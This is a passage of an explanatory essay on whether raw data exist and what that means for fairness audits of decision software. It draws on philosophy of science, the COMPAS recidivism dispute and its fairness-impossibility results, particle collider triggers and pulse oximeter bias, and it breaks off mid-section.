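# Whether Raw Data Exists, and What the Answer Means for Algorithmic Fairness

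## The claim, its origin and the terms it uses

Raw data, in the ordinary sense, are records that nobody has yet processed or analysed. Many historians and philosophers of science hold that no such records exist, because someone has to decide what to record, how to categorise it and which entries to discard before there is anything to analyse. Others hold that facts can be understood without interpretation, either because having enough of them makes theory unnecessary or because the world, not the observer, determines what a reliable instrument records. The disagreement matters in practice when software trained on records helps decide who gets bail, a job or medical care, because checking whether the software treats groups fairly also requires records.

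An arrest record in Broward County, Florida, gives a name, date of birth, race, charge and date, and it reflects several decisions. A police officer chose to make an arrest when a warning might have been enough. Someone picked the charge. Someone also chose the person's race from the sheriff's office's fixed list (black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American, and "Other" for the rest). More decisions followed in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, used such records to find out which defendants had reoffended. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* lists their rules. They did not count traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date, or charges for crimes that predated the defendant's risk assessment as new offences. For most of the analysis, they counted a new arrest only if it came within two years. They matched risk scores to criminal records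 by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

The *interpretation thesis* is the claim that every dataset reflects choices about selection, classification or processing that the world alone did not determine. *Data* here means records that someone keeps and uses as evidence for a claim. Such records can still be accurate; an arrest record, for example, may correctly state whom the police arrested, on what date and on what charge.

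### Where the slogan came from

Geoffrey Bowker, an informatics professor, coined the usual wording of the claim in *Memory Practices in the Sciences* (2005). He wrote that raw data is "both an oxymoron and a bad idea", and added that data "should be cooked with care". The fuller passage, which danah boyd and Kate Crawford quote at the start of *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012), is about database design. Bowker wanted databases flexible enough to represent different timescales, places and materials. His remark began as advice to people who build databases, and it makes sense only if they can cook data well or badly.

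boyd and Crawford had a different opponent in view. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, had written that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves" and that theories of human behaviour could go. boyd and Crawford answered that they do not. Before anyone analyses social media posts, someone has to clean them, which means deciding which attributes to count and which to ignore, and boyd and Crawford call that process inherently subjective. They add that not all interpretations are equal, a qualification that tends to drop out when others repeat the point.

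The slogan became a book title in 2013, when the media historian Lisa Gitelman edited the essay collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*. The introduction, which she wrote with Virginia Jackson, is much milder than the title. Gitelman and Jackson want the title to work as "a friendly reminder and a prompt" rather than as a thesis. They call the point a truism and think people value data despite it, just as people buy "jumbo shrimp" despite the contradiction in the name. Their main argument is about the verbs people use with data: collect, enter, compile, store, process, mine, interpret. Interpretation comes last in the list but "haunts its predecessors", because nobody can collect a thing without first picking it out as something to collect. They qualify this by saying that collection presupposes interpretation "at a certain level", and they deny that they are calling objectivity bad or mythical.

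Other writers were less careful. Niccolò Tempini, in a *Book Review* (2013) for the London School of Economics, took the title as a statement of the book's main argument, that there is no such thing as raw data. Crawford, in a post quoted in the Social Media Collective's *the hidden biases in big data* (2013), wrote that data sets "are not objective; they are creations of human design". The second clause doesn't establish the first, since a ruler is also a creation of human design, and two people who use it properly get the same length. The statistician Nick Barrowman, in *Why Data Is Never Raw* (2018), argued that raw data is conceptually impossible, not just practically so, because collecting data is already a form of processing. This is right if "processing" includes looking at one thing rather than another, but the broader the definition, the less follows from the conclusion.

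The history of the word "data" complicates the slogan. In a chapter of Gitelman's volume, the historian Daniel Rosenberg traces the word to the Latin for "given". In Euclid's geometry, the data are the quantities given in a problem, as opposed to the ones sought. The earliest English use in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, from 1646, is a "heap of data" in a theological tract, meaning propositions accepted for the sake of argument, such as that priests should be called to prayer. Rosenberg points out that data, unlike facts, can be false and still be data. On this account, calling a statement data describes its role in an argument, regardless of whether it is true or how anyone arrived at it. The word's typical use changed over the eighteenth century. Mathematics and theology supplied roughly 70% of the uses early in the century and about 20% at the end, by which time writers mostly meant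 the results of experiment, experience or collection. People had begun to think of data as what an investigation produces, while still treating them as the starting point of an argument.

Rosenberg's own figures show that interpreting search results can reveal more about the eighteenth century than uncorrected counts do. He searched some 136,000 digitised books and found up to 10,545 that seemed to contain "data". Most of the hits were Latin, and one was the name of a giant, King Data. After reading and sorting them, he kept about 2,300. The use of Latin was falling while the English word was rising, so the uncorrected counts largely hid the trend. He admits that he discarded too much, because the scanning software also missed real instances.

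### Four things "interpreted" can mean

Much of the argument over raw data depends on the ambiguity of the word "interpreted", which can mean that someone selected the data, classified them, processed them with a model, or shaped them by a value judgement.

Selection is the most general. Travis Williams, another contributor to Gitelman's volume, argues that any collection of records is "already interpreted by the fact that it is a set", because it includes some things and leaves out others. ProPublica obtained scores for 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 whom officials had assessed before trial. Leaving out the other 6,853 did not make the remaining records less accurate, but it limited what those records could be evidence for.

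Classification puts different things under one heading. For example, a person who would have chosen two races from the sheriff's list, or none, was still recorded under one.

Processing through a model means that the recorded value is the result of a calculation that relies on assumptions. Barrowman's example is a sound level meter in a factory. The meter registers changes in air pressure, but the loudness it reports is adjusted for the human ear's differing sensitivity to different frequencies, and usually averaged over a period of time. Philosophers call such a reading *theory-laden* because its content, or its value as evidence, depends on background assumptions. Matching court files by name and birth date is a simpler model, which assumes that two files with the same details belong to the same person.

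A choice involves a value judgement when it depends on what somebody thinks is important. Leaving traffic tickets out of the definition of "reoffending", for example, reflects the view that a bail court shouldn't worry about speeding. Most people would agree with that view, but they couldn't establish it by measurement.

The interpretation thesis needs only one of the first three to be present in any given dataset, which is why Gitelman and Jackson can call it a truism. That every dataset carries value judgements is a much stronger claim, and examples of selection are not enough to support it. A gardener who writes down the rainfall each morning has selected a garden and a time of day, but it would take a further argument to show that the record carries value judgements.

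How people make data is a separate question from what the data can prove. boyd and Crawford address both within a page, saying first that interpretation begins as soon as a researcher asks what a result means, and then that cleaning data is subjective too. Either claim could be true without the other. The number of people who reoffended in Broward County depends on what counts as reoffending, but once that is fixed, a count can be wrong. And even a flawless record of every arrest would not show whether the arrests were just.

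Opponents of the thesis differ on this point. *Strong empiricism* is the view that enough data can settle a question without theory or judgement, and Anderson's article is its best-known statement. *Moderate empiricism* grants that people choose the question and the instrument, but holds that, if the instrument is reliable, the world determines the answer. A moderate empiricist can accept nearly everything in Gitelman and Jackson's introduction. Refuting the moderate view therefore requires showing that people's choices, rather than the world, determined the answer, and not only that people made choices.

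### Measuring fairness

An *automated decision system* is software that makes or guides decisions about people, such as whom to hire, treat or investigate. A *fairness audit* systematically checks whether such a system treats groups of people differently, and whether the difference is justified. The auditor usually compares the system's predictions with records of what happened afterwards. These records serve as the *ground truth*, the labels used to judge whether each prediction was right or wrong.

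A yes-or-no prediction has four possible results, which statisticians arrange in a table called a *confusion matrix*. If a system flags people as likely to reoffend, a *true positive* is someone it flagged who reoffended, and a *false positive* is someone it flagged who did not. A *false negative* is someone it did not flag who reoffended, and a *true negative* is someone it did not flag who did not reoffend. The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome, flagged or not.

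COMPAS, a commercial tool then sold by Northpointe, is the standard example. It uses a defendant's questionnaire answers and other information to produce risk scores from 1 to 10, which Broward County used mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a flag and compared these flags with new arrests over two years. ProPublica published the counts and the first two rates below; the last two rates can be calculated from the counts.

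| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| False discovery rate | 37.03% | 40.87% |
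| Base rate | 51.43% | 39.36% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome who were wrongly flagged. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had flagged black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. It made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants. Almost half of those who were later rearrested had been rated low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

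Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test. *Response to ProPublica*, a web page from the company, which was later renamed equivant, says that ProPublica relied on statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates of reoffending. Northpointe looked instead at the share of defendants flagged by COMPAS who went on to reoffend, which ProPublica had itself reported as 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The share of flags that turn out wrong, called the *false discovery rate*, was therefore slightly higher for white defendants, at 41% compared with 37% for black defendants.

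Both sides used the same 805 black defendants, whom COMPAS had flagged but who were not rearrested. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 black defendants who were not rearrested, and Northpointe's measure divides it by the 2,174 whom COMPAS had flagged. Both calculations are correct. The first matters to a defendant who will stay out of trouble and wants to know the chance of being treated as dangerous anyway. The second matters to a judge who has a flagged defendant in court and wants the flag to mean the same thing for every defendant.

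A related standard is *calibration*, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. It is stricter in one way, since it applies to each score separately, but it doesn't guarantee equal false discovery rates. If one group's flagged members mostly score 9 and the other's mostly score 5, the first group's flags will be correct more often, even though each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and that its flags were about equally reliable for the two groups. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have long accepted calibration as a standard of fairness, so the developer did not invent the test to suit its product.

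### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova also showed that the gap in error rates was no accident of COMPAS. Write p for a group's base rate, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the share of flags that turn out right. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

This is an arithmetic identity, so it holds for any table of the kind above. The first factor is the number of reoffenders for each non-reoffender, the middle one is the number of false flags for each correct flag, and the last is the share of reoffenders whom the system flags. Their product simplifies to false positives divided by non-reoffenders.

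Suppose a system assesses two groups of 1,000 people, with reoffending base rates of 50% and 40%. In each group, it catches 60% of reoffenders, and 60% of its flags are right. In the first group, it correctly flags 300 of 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 200 of 500 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second, it correctly flags 240 of 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags 160 of 600 non-reoffenders, a rate of about 27%. The gap comes entirely from the base rates, not from treating the groups differently, and it disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictor is perfect and makes no false flags. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a parallel result for scores rather than flags. They showed that calibrated scores cannot have equal averages across groups both for reoffenders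 and for non-reoffenders, except in the same two cases.

In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica denied having neglected base rates. It cited a regression in which black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. It also cited likelihood ratios, which measure how much a flag should raise the odds that someone reoffends. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants. From these ratios, ProPublica mistakenly inferred that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with a higher score. Its own table shows that 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, against 63% of black defendants, because white defendants started from lower odds. ProPublica had a stronger answer to Northpointe's objection to counting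 medium scores as flags. When only high scores were counted, black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend.

Someone who runs such a system can choose which inequality to accept, but Chouldechova calculates that bringing the black false positive rate down to the white one while keeping flags equally reliable would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the reliability of flags differ a little between groups, for instance by using different cut-offs, because a flag can bring a harsher penalty. When it does, the gap in average penalty between black and white non-reoffenders is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the size of the extra penalty. If a flag instead brings help, such as drug treatment, this argument for equal false positive rates is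 much weaker.

Later work has measured the conflict but not removed it. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that for a yes-or-no outcome the total unfairness, summed over calibration and the two balance conditions, equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of those with the outcome and its share of those without. (In the table above, black defendants are 66% of those rearrested and 55% of the rest.) A more accurate score therefore has less total unfairness. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that equal error rates and equally reliable flags are possible at once if people change their behavior in response to the rule. Chouldechova's equation still applies, so for an imperfect rule this can happen only if the response makes the groups' base rates equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026)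 proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria, however long, can certify that a system is fair.

All of these results take the base rates as given, in Rosenberg's sense. The Broward County base rates are calculated from arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found a processing error that had raised the overall rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica had relied on, but it affected the share of flags that turn out to be right, which was Northpointe's measure.

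## What data are, and three senses of "raw"

When other researchers checked ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, they started from the file of defendants that ProPublica had put together. For them the file was raw data, despite all the decisions that had already gone into it.

According to Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, scientists often call a dataset raw because it is the input to their study, even if someone else has already processed it heavily. Such data are *relatively raw*, meaning unprocessed relative to the next step. Relatively raw data clearly exist, but any amount of interpretation may already have gone into them.

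"Raw data" can also mean the *earliest record* that somebody kept and others can check, such as a page in a laboratory notebook. *Data and Phenomena* (Woodward, 1989) describes data similarly, as whatever registers on a measuring or recording device in a form that people can perceive and inspect. People can get such records wrong by misreading a dial, swapping two digits or making the numbers up. Subtler mistakes, such as overlooking a confounding factor, happen when someone uses the records to support a wider claim.

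Finally, data would be *absolutely raw* if they were free of all interpretation, including any choice about what to record and what to call it. The slogan that "raw data" is an oxymoron is a claim about absolutely raw data.

### A thermometer reading

Suppose a nurse takes a patient's temperature with a mercury thermometer. Heat makes the mercury expand up a narrow tube, so the instrument really shows a height, which someone has to convert into a temperature. If the column stands at 40 mm in melting ice (0°C) and at 240 mm in boiling water (100°C), then for any other height h in millimetres

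T = 100 × (h − 40) / (240 − 40).

A height of 114 mm gives 37°C. The formula assumes that the column rises by the same amount for every degree, which is a claim about mercury and glass. Taking the result as the patient's temperature requires more assumptions, such as that the nurse left the thermometer in long enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) treats all observations as theory-laden in this sense. False assumptions would undermine the nurse's use of the reading, even if the nurse had never thought about them.

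If the nurse wrote down "114 mm", the height would be the earliest record. But thermometers usually have degrees printed on the glass. The manufacturer has already converted heights to degrees, so the nurse writes down 37 and nobody records a height. The earliest record is already processed. This does little harm here, because anyone who knows the two fixed points can work back to 114 mm. The philosopher Nora Boyd, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, recommends keeping metadata (notes on how people collected and processed the data) so that later researchers can "rewind" the processing in this way. But they can't recover three readings if the nurse wrote down only the average.

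Modern instruments often process measurements before anyone sees them. Harris (2002), in *Data Models and the Acquisition and Manipulation of Data*, argues that in many experiments scientists never have unprocessed data, only a processed version that he calls a data model, and that they cannot separate acquiring the data from manipulating them. Barrowman points out that digital instruments may also automatically discard measurements they identify as faulty. A thermometer that did this would still produce an earliest record, but nobody could use that record to check whether the discarded readings were faulty.

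The philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli thinks that any line between original marks and processed data is arbitrary. *What Counts as Scientific Data?* (Leonelli 2015) discusses a gel that Fred Sanger and his collaborators made in 1977 to show the DNA sequence of a virus. Biologists represent the stripes on the gel with the letters G, A, T and C. Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, a historian of science, counts the stripes as traces and only the letters as data. Leonelli objects that scientists now generate much of their data digitally, in formats chosen to suit databases, so there is no clear point where traces end and processing begins. That is a good reason not to define data by how little anyone has processed them. But keeping the gel can still matter a lot, because someone who suspects a transcription error needs to check it.

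None of the nurse's possible records is absolutely raw. Someone chose to use mercury, to measure in the mouth rather than the armpit, to do it at a particular moment, and to read the top of the column. But once they had made those choices, the patient's temperature determined how high the mercury rose.

### Data and phenomena

Many philosophers have assumed that scientific theories explain what people observe. Ernest Nagel, for example, gave "lead melts at 327°C" as a law about observable things. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, replied that nobody observes this. In one standard method, the experimenter puts powdered lead in a thin tube with a temperature sensor on the outside, and reads the temperature as soon as the tube changes colour. There is always a small gap between the metal and the sensor, and the experimenter may notice the change a little late. Repeated trials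 therefore give slightly different readings, even if the equipment works properly.

Suppose five trials give 327.1, 327.3, 327.6, 327.7 and 327.8°C. The mean is 327.5°C, which is not one of the readings. The standard error, a measure of how far the mean is likely to be from the true value, is the standard deviation of the readings divided by the square root of their number. Here it is 0.29/√5, or about 0.13°C. The calculation assumes that the many small causes of error act independently, are about equally large, push readings up as often as down, and add together. It also assumes no systematic error. A sensor that always read two degrees too high would raise all five readings without changing the standard error.

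Bogen and Woodward call the readings *data* and the melting point a *phenomenon*, meaning a stable feature that recurs in different settings and that people can detect by different methods. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327°C, but not why the third reading was 327.6, because that reading also depended on the purity of the sample, the sensor and the experimenter's attention.

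Their main example from physics is the 1973 detection of weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between subatomic particles. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks and thought roughly 100 of them were evidence of neutral currents. An American team used electronic detectors and, in its crucial run, interpreted 8 of about 330 records as evidence. The two kinds of data had little in common, and each depended on one laboratory's equipment, but neutral currents also occur in nature, for instance in many kinds of radioactive decay.

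If raw data are readings that people can observe and that no theory has to predict or explain, then on this account raw data exist. Jacoby and Leonelli disagree about whether Bogen and Woodward accept raw data in any stronger sense. Jacoby (2020), in *Data identity and perspectivism*, calls theirs a *representational* account, on which data are largely free of theory and the scientist's own influence counts only as noise. Leonelli (2019), in *What distinguishes data from models?*, reads them as denying that raw data exist, if that means unmediated access to reality. Leonelli's reading fits the 1988 paper better. Bogen and Woodward accept that there are earliest records, but they don't treat these as absolutely raw, and they stress how heavily data depend on the design of the experiment and the people who run it.

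Unreliable experiments can still produce data, because reliability determines only whether data are good evidence. Jacoby also describes data, on the representational account, as the records that reliable experiments produce, which is too narrow. Woodward says that Joseph Weber's attempt to detect gravitational radiation produced data, in the form of vibrations in metal bars, even though they turned out not to be evidence for any phenomenon of interest.

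In the nurse's case, the reading of 37°C is data, and the normal temperature of the human body is a phenomenon. The patient's own temperature that morning is neither, since it isn't a record or a stable, recurring feature of the world. Bogen and Woodward accept that there are borderline cases. This one matters for fairness audits because whether a particular defendant reoffended is also a fact about one person that an auditor has to infer from records.

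*Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction* (Schindler 2009) raises the main objection to the account, which is that people still rely on theory when they judge whether data are reliable. The nurse's trust in the thermometer, for example, depends on the claim that mercury expands evenly. Bogen and Woodward respond that calling such things theory-laden explains very little, and that the useful questions are specific ones, such as how large the error is likely to be. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks theory-ladenness alone discredits a reading. But it doesn't show that people can judge reliability without theory, and the thermometer example suggests they can't.

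### Suppes's models of data

Suppes (1962), in *Models of Data*, had already argued that scientists cannot compare a theory directly with an experiment. In his example, a person presses one of two keys on each of 600 trials, and after each press a light comes on above one of the keys. According to the theory, if the light is above the key the person just pressed, the probability p of pressing that key next time rises to (1 − θ)p + θ, where θ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.1 and p is 0.5, the new probability is 0.55. But an experimenter cannot observe θ directly, and the theory describes infinite sequences of trials, which nobody can run.

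Suppes therefore put a *model of the data* between the theory and the laboratory. For 40 people, it is an ordered list of 40 sequences, each giving 600 key presses and the lights that followed. The list has to pass statistical tests of whether the lights came on at the intended rates for every person, whether the rates stayed constant, and whether they were independent of earlier trials. Passing indicates that the experiment was well run, whether or not the learning theory is any good. The list leaves out nearly everything else, including loud noises, bad smells and the wrong time of day. Suppes puts these at the bottom of his hierarchy, among the things that experimenters try to control and then assume made no difference.

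A ward's model of the data might be a chart of each patient's temperatures, made after someone has checked that repeated readings agree. A researcher would test a theory of fever against this chart. On this view, only what Suppes calls "the complete experimental experience" could count as absolutely raw data, and nobody compares a theory with that.

Bokulich and Parker object that Suppes treats data models as abstract mathematical structures, and so never explains why a list of numbers is about patients rather than something else. Leonelli objects to Suppes's view that once data are in standard form, every remaining question about evaluating them is formal. If the ward's thermometer always reads one degree low, the chart can pass every test of consistency and still be wrong. Suppes could answer that this fault in the experiment belongs at a lower level of his hierarchy, and he did insist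 that the analysis has to cover every level. But that answer only helps people who can still examine the thermometer, not someone who receives the chart years later.

### Data as evidence that can travel

On Leonelli's *relational* account, an object is data if people treat it as potential evidence for claims about phenomena and can circulate it. Photographs, specimens and even a colony of genetically engineered mice can be data. The same object may be data in one investigation and not in another. Leonelli thinks the idea of raw data comes from records such as photographs of chicken embryos, which are as close as a biologist can get to documenting the organism itself. People make these records with instruments and for a purpose, even though the records look like something given.

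If this is right, absolutely raw data can't exist, because nothing is data until someone treats it as evidence. Relatively raw data can exist, because Leonelli distinguishes data from models by what people use them for, not by how much they have been processed. The height of the mercury isn't data while nobody pays attention to it, but the nurse's note is data once someone keeps it as possible evidence and can pass it on.

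Jacoby has three objections. The first is that the account is too broad. A computer model's forecast that a hurricane will hit a certain town is evidence, but people trust it much less than the measurements they fed into the model, and calling both "data" hides the difference. The second is that if expecting a record to be useful is enough to make it data, the use someone later finds for it can't change what data it is. The third is that data can stay the same when their medium and purpose change. Robert Millikan pencilled his measurements of 175 charged oil drops into notebooks, an archive microfilmed the notebooks, and decades later Allan Franklin used copies to check whether the drops Millikan had left out affected his result. That check made sense only if Franklin had the same data as Millikan.

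Leonelli has answers to some of this. She deliberately counts simulation results as data, and she denies that copying a dataset into a new format necessarily changes its scientific significance. Her account explains well when an object serves as data, but Jacoby is right about Millikan on the separate question of whether two objects contain the same data.

The hurricane is a harder case for Leonelli. Bokulich and Parker avoid the problem by defining data as records of the results of an inquiry that involves interacting with the world. They agree with Leonelli that what data are evidence for depends partly on who is using them. Wind affects how much rain a gauge catches, so one meteorologist may correct a reading of 35 mm for wind to estimate the rainfall, while another who already knows the rainfall may use the same reading to estimate the wind speed. But the causes of the reading limit what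 anyone can learn from it, so nobody could use it to estimate the mass of a distant asteroid.

### Jacoby's compromise

In his own *perspectival* account, Jacoby keeps the idea that data represent something. He defines data as records, and argues that making a record requires classifying the thing recorded. To record the melting temperature of lead, someone has to judge that the sample is lead, and that an unusual reading came from the same kind of event as the others. These judgements depend on a *perspective*, which includes knowledge of instruments, techniques and categories, but Jacoby thinks they depend much less on any particular theory.

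A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him on this. The chemist Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier to test a gas by mixing it with another gas over water and noting how far the water level moved. Priestley thought the change measured phlogiston, a substance he believed burning released, while Lavoisier came to think it measured oxygen. They still reported the same water levels, so their records, though not free of all interpretation, didn't depend on the interpretation in dispute.

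Jacoby holds that data stay the same through copying and reuse but can change when people adopt new categories. Near the end of the second century, Chinese astronomers recorded a "guest star", a term that covered both comets and exploding stars. In 1992 the astronomer Stephen Thorsett argued that this guest star was a particular supernova, after comparing the recorded date, position and brightness with modern estimates, including the age of a pulsar that the explosion may have left behind. Jacoby concludes that the data changed from a record of a new star to a record of a supernova. He denies that this was only a new interpretation. A translator can turn French into English and back again using only the text, but Thorsett needed modern astronomy, and the original observers would have had to learn that astronomy to use his result.

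A simpler account, however, is that the astronomers had recorded a supernova all along without knowing it. Jacoby accepts that a rough description, of a small bright light at a certain time and place, still applies after the change, but he replies that it fits too many objects to be useful to a modern astronomer, who needs a record of one specific event. This shows that the record became more useful, but not that it became different data. Thorsett could test his identification only because the old date and position had stayed fixed.

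On the perspectival account, earliest records exist but absolutely raw data don't, because every record involves a classification. A reading of 37°C remains the same data when a clerk copies it from the chart into a computer. If doctors later decided that mouth and armpit temperatures were two different quantities, Jacoby could say that an old entry marked only "temperature" had become different data. A critic would say that the entry had always been either a mouth or an armpit temperature, and that the nurse had failed to note which.

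### Differences before anyone interprets them

In *Data*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi offers the best candidate for absolutely raw data. He imagines erasing the symbols on a page one by one. The blank page left at the end is still a datum, because it differs from a page with writing on it. Only removing every possible difference would eliminate all the data, so Floridi defines a datum as x being distinct from y, whatever x and y are.

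He applies the definition at three levels. The first is differences between symbols, such as the digits 37 and 38 on the nurse's chart. The second is differences between physical states that serve as signals, such as two heights of the mercury. The third is differences in the world itself before anyone interprets them, which Floridi calls *dedomena*, from the Greek title of Euclid's book on givens. For the thermometer, these would be whatever differences in the patient's body make the mercury stand higher on one day than on another. Calling them differences in temperature already interprets them, and Floridi says that no example of dedomena is possible. People don't experience dedomena directly but infer that they exist, because without them there would be nothing for experience to be about.

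If dedomena are data, then raw data exist in the strongest sense. But dedomena aren't records, so they don't fit Jacoby's account or Bokulich and Parker's, and people can't pass them around, which Leonelli requires of data. Bokulich and Parker also object that identifying data with pieces of reality leaves little room for data to misinform. The nurse's chart can be wrong about the state of the patient's body, which can't itself be wrong about anything.

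Floridi could reply that records need an anchor outside themselves, which dedomena provide. That is a reason to believe in a world independent of the records, which Bogen and Woodward, Jacoby, and Bokulich and Parker also accept, but not to call that world data. Floridi himself describes dedomena as "proto-epistemic", meaning that they come before knowledge, and he holds that nothing is a datum in itself.

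If data must be records, absolutely raw data are impossible almost by definition, because somebody has to decide whether to make a record and what to put in it. A patient's temperature doesn't depend on that decision, so a second nurse with another thermometer can discover that the first reading was wrong.

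## Deciding what to observe and measure

Most people who defend the interpretation thesis start from decisions like the nurse's. Anyone who makes a record must choose what to observe, which attribute to record, which instrument to use, and where and when to use it. The world does not determine these choices, and different ones would have produced a different dataset. Defenders conclude from this that the dataset carries an interpretation. Barrowman argues this way and cites the social scientist Rob Kitchin, who prefers the term *capta*, Latin for "taken", to *data*, Latin for "given".

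One of Barrowman's examples is a door-to-door survey of household incomes in a poor country. Someone chose the household rather than the person as the unit, annual income as the attribute, and a question on the doorstep as the instrument. People don't always make such choices deliberately, and a surveyor may ask about income only because the last survey did. But this *argument from collection* requires only that someone could have done otherwise.

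The claim that the world does not dictate the choices is truer of aims than of methods. Nothing about the households requires anyone to study their income. But once someone wants to know it, facts about the households make some methods more accurate than others. For example, people may understate their earnings if they expect the tax office to see their answers, and families who live partly by barter may be unable to give a figure.

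Other choices would have produced a different dataset, but different datasets need not disagree. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same stone swing on a string. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the Aristotelian would treat the stone as trying to fall, and would record its weight, its starting height and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo would treat the swing as part of a circle, and would record the radius, the angle and the time per swing. The two sets of records would have no entry in common, but a third person could make both without contradiction. Showing that a choice affected the answer requires two datasets that answer the same question differently.

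### Seeing what one expects

Kuhn and the philosopher Norwood Hanson thought that theory affects what scientists see as well as where they look. Hanson wrote in 1958 that seeing is itself theory-laden, and Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists with different theories don't have the same visual experience when they look at the same thing. If they were right, nobody could avoid interpretation by recording everything in view.

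Kuhn relied partly on an experiment by the psychologists Bruner and Postman, who gave people brief glimpses of playing cards, some of which were the wrong colour. People who were shown a black four of hearts reported an ordinary red one. After seeing the card repeatedly, they began to say that it looked wrong, and eventually they described it correctly. Kuhn concluded that people need the concept of a black heart before they can see one. But the experiment also shows that people can come to see a card they didn't expect if they get enough chances to look at it.

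The physicist Arthur Worthington had a similar experience. In 1875 he was studying how drops of liquid splash on a hard surface. He lit the drops with flashes and drew the images the flashes left in his eyes. His drawings showed symmetrical splashes, with rays spreading evenly from the centre. When he switched to photography in 1894, he was shocked to see irregular splats. He went back to his old drawings and found that he had drawn some lopsided splashes but had dismissed them as accidents.

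The old drawings suggest that Worthington clearly saw at least some of the irregular splashes. He left them out of his account because he was looking for the ideal splash. Historians often tell this as a story about perception, but it is better evidence for the argument from collection than for Kuhn. Photography still required him to choose a moment and an angle, but once he had photographed a lopsided splash, his expectations could not change its shape in the image.

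Expectation can also lead observers to report things that aren't there, as a dispute between Pettersson's and Rutherford's physics laboratories showed. Researchers in both laboratories bombarded elements with radiation and watched a screen for faint flashes, which would mean that the atoms were breaking up. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes from silicon and several other elements, and Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated normal conditions with an arrangement in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate either way, and both laboratories agreed to reject the data. Chadwick's test worked because he could block the particles and see whether the reports changed, which someone who has only the finished records can't do.

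### What a particle collider throws away

Selection can be drastic even in a very rigorous science. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, makes bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second inside each of its two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS. Nobody could store all the readings, so physicists use a system called a *trigger* to pick out the crossings worth keeping. Custom electronics take a few millionths of a second to check for signs such as a high-energy electron, and pass on about 100,000 crossings a second. Software examines these more closely and keeps a few thousand a second at most. More than 99.9% of the crossings leave no record that anyone can revisit.

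Physicists choose the signs using theories about what interesting events look like. A new kind of particle that produced only unremarkable debris could therefore go unnoticed for years. This is the strongest version of the argument from collection, because the choices are explicit, depend on theory, and can't be reversed.

Physicists can, however, measure much of what the trigger does. They keep some crossings at random and others that pass looser tests, and use these to estimate the trigger's efficiency, which is the share of a given kind of event that it keeps. If the efficiency is 90% and they have recorded 900 such events, they estimate that 900/0.9, or 1,000, took place. The correction works only for kinds of event that somebody has thought of or that are common enough to appear in the random sample. Within those limits, the choice of what to record does not determine how many events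 physicists estimate took place.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates *oxygen saturation*, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines two wavelengths of light, red and infrared, through the finger. Haemoglobin absorbs the two differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen, so the device can calculate a ratio and convert it into a percentage. Skin pigment also absorbs light. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, an experiment on live pigs, found that pigment made the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen, so the device's output changed less than it should have.

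In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with tests of arterial blood, which measure saturation directly. According to Physician's Weekly (2021), their first group supplied 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients, all receiving extra oxygen. They looked for *occult hypoxaemia*, which is low blood oxygen that the oximeter misses. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, reports that when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients.

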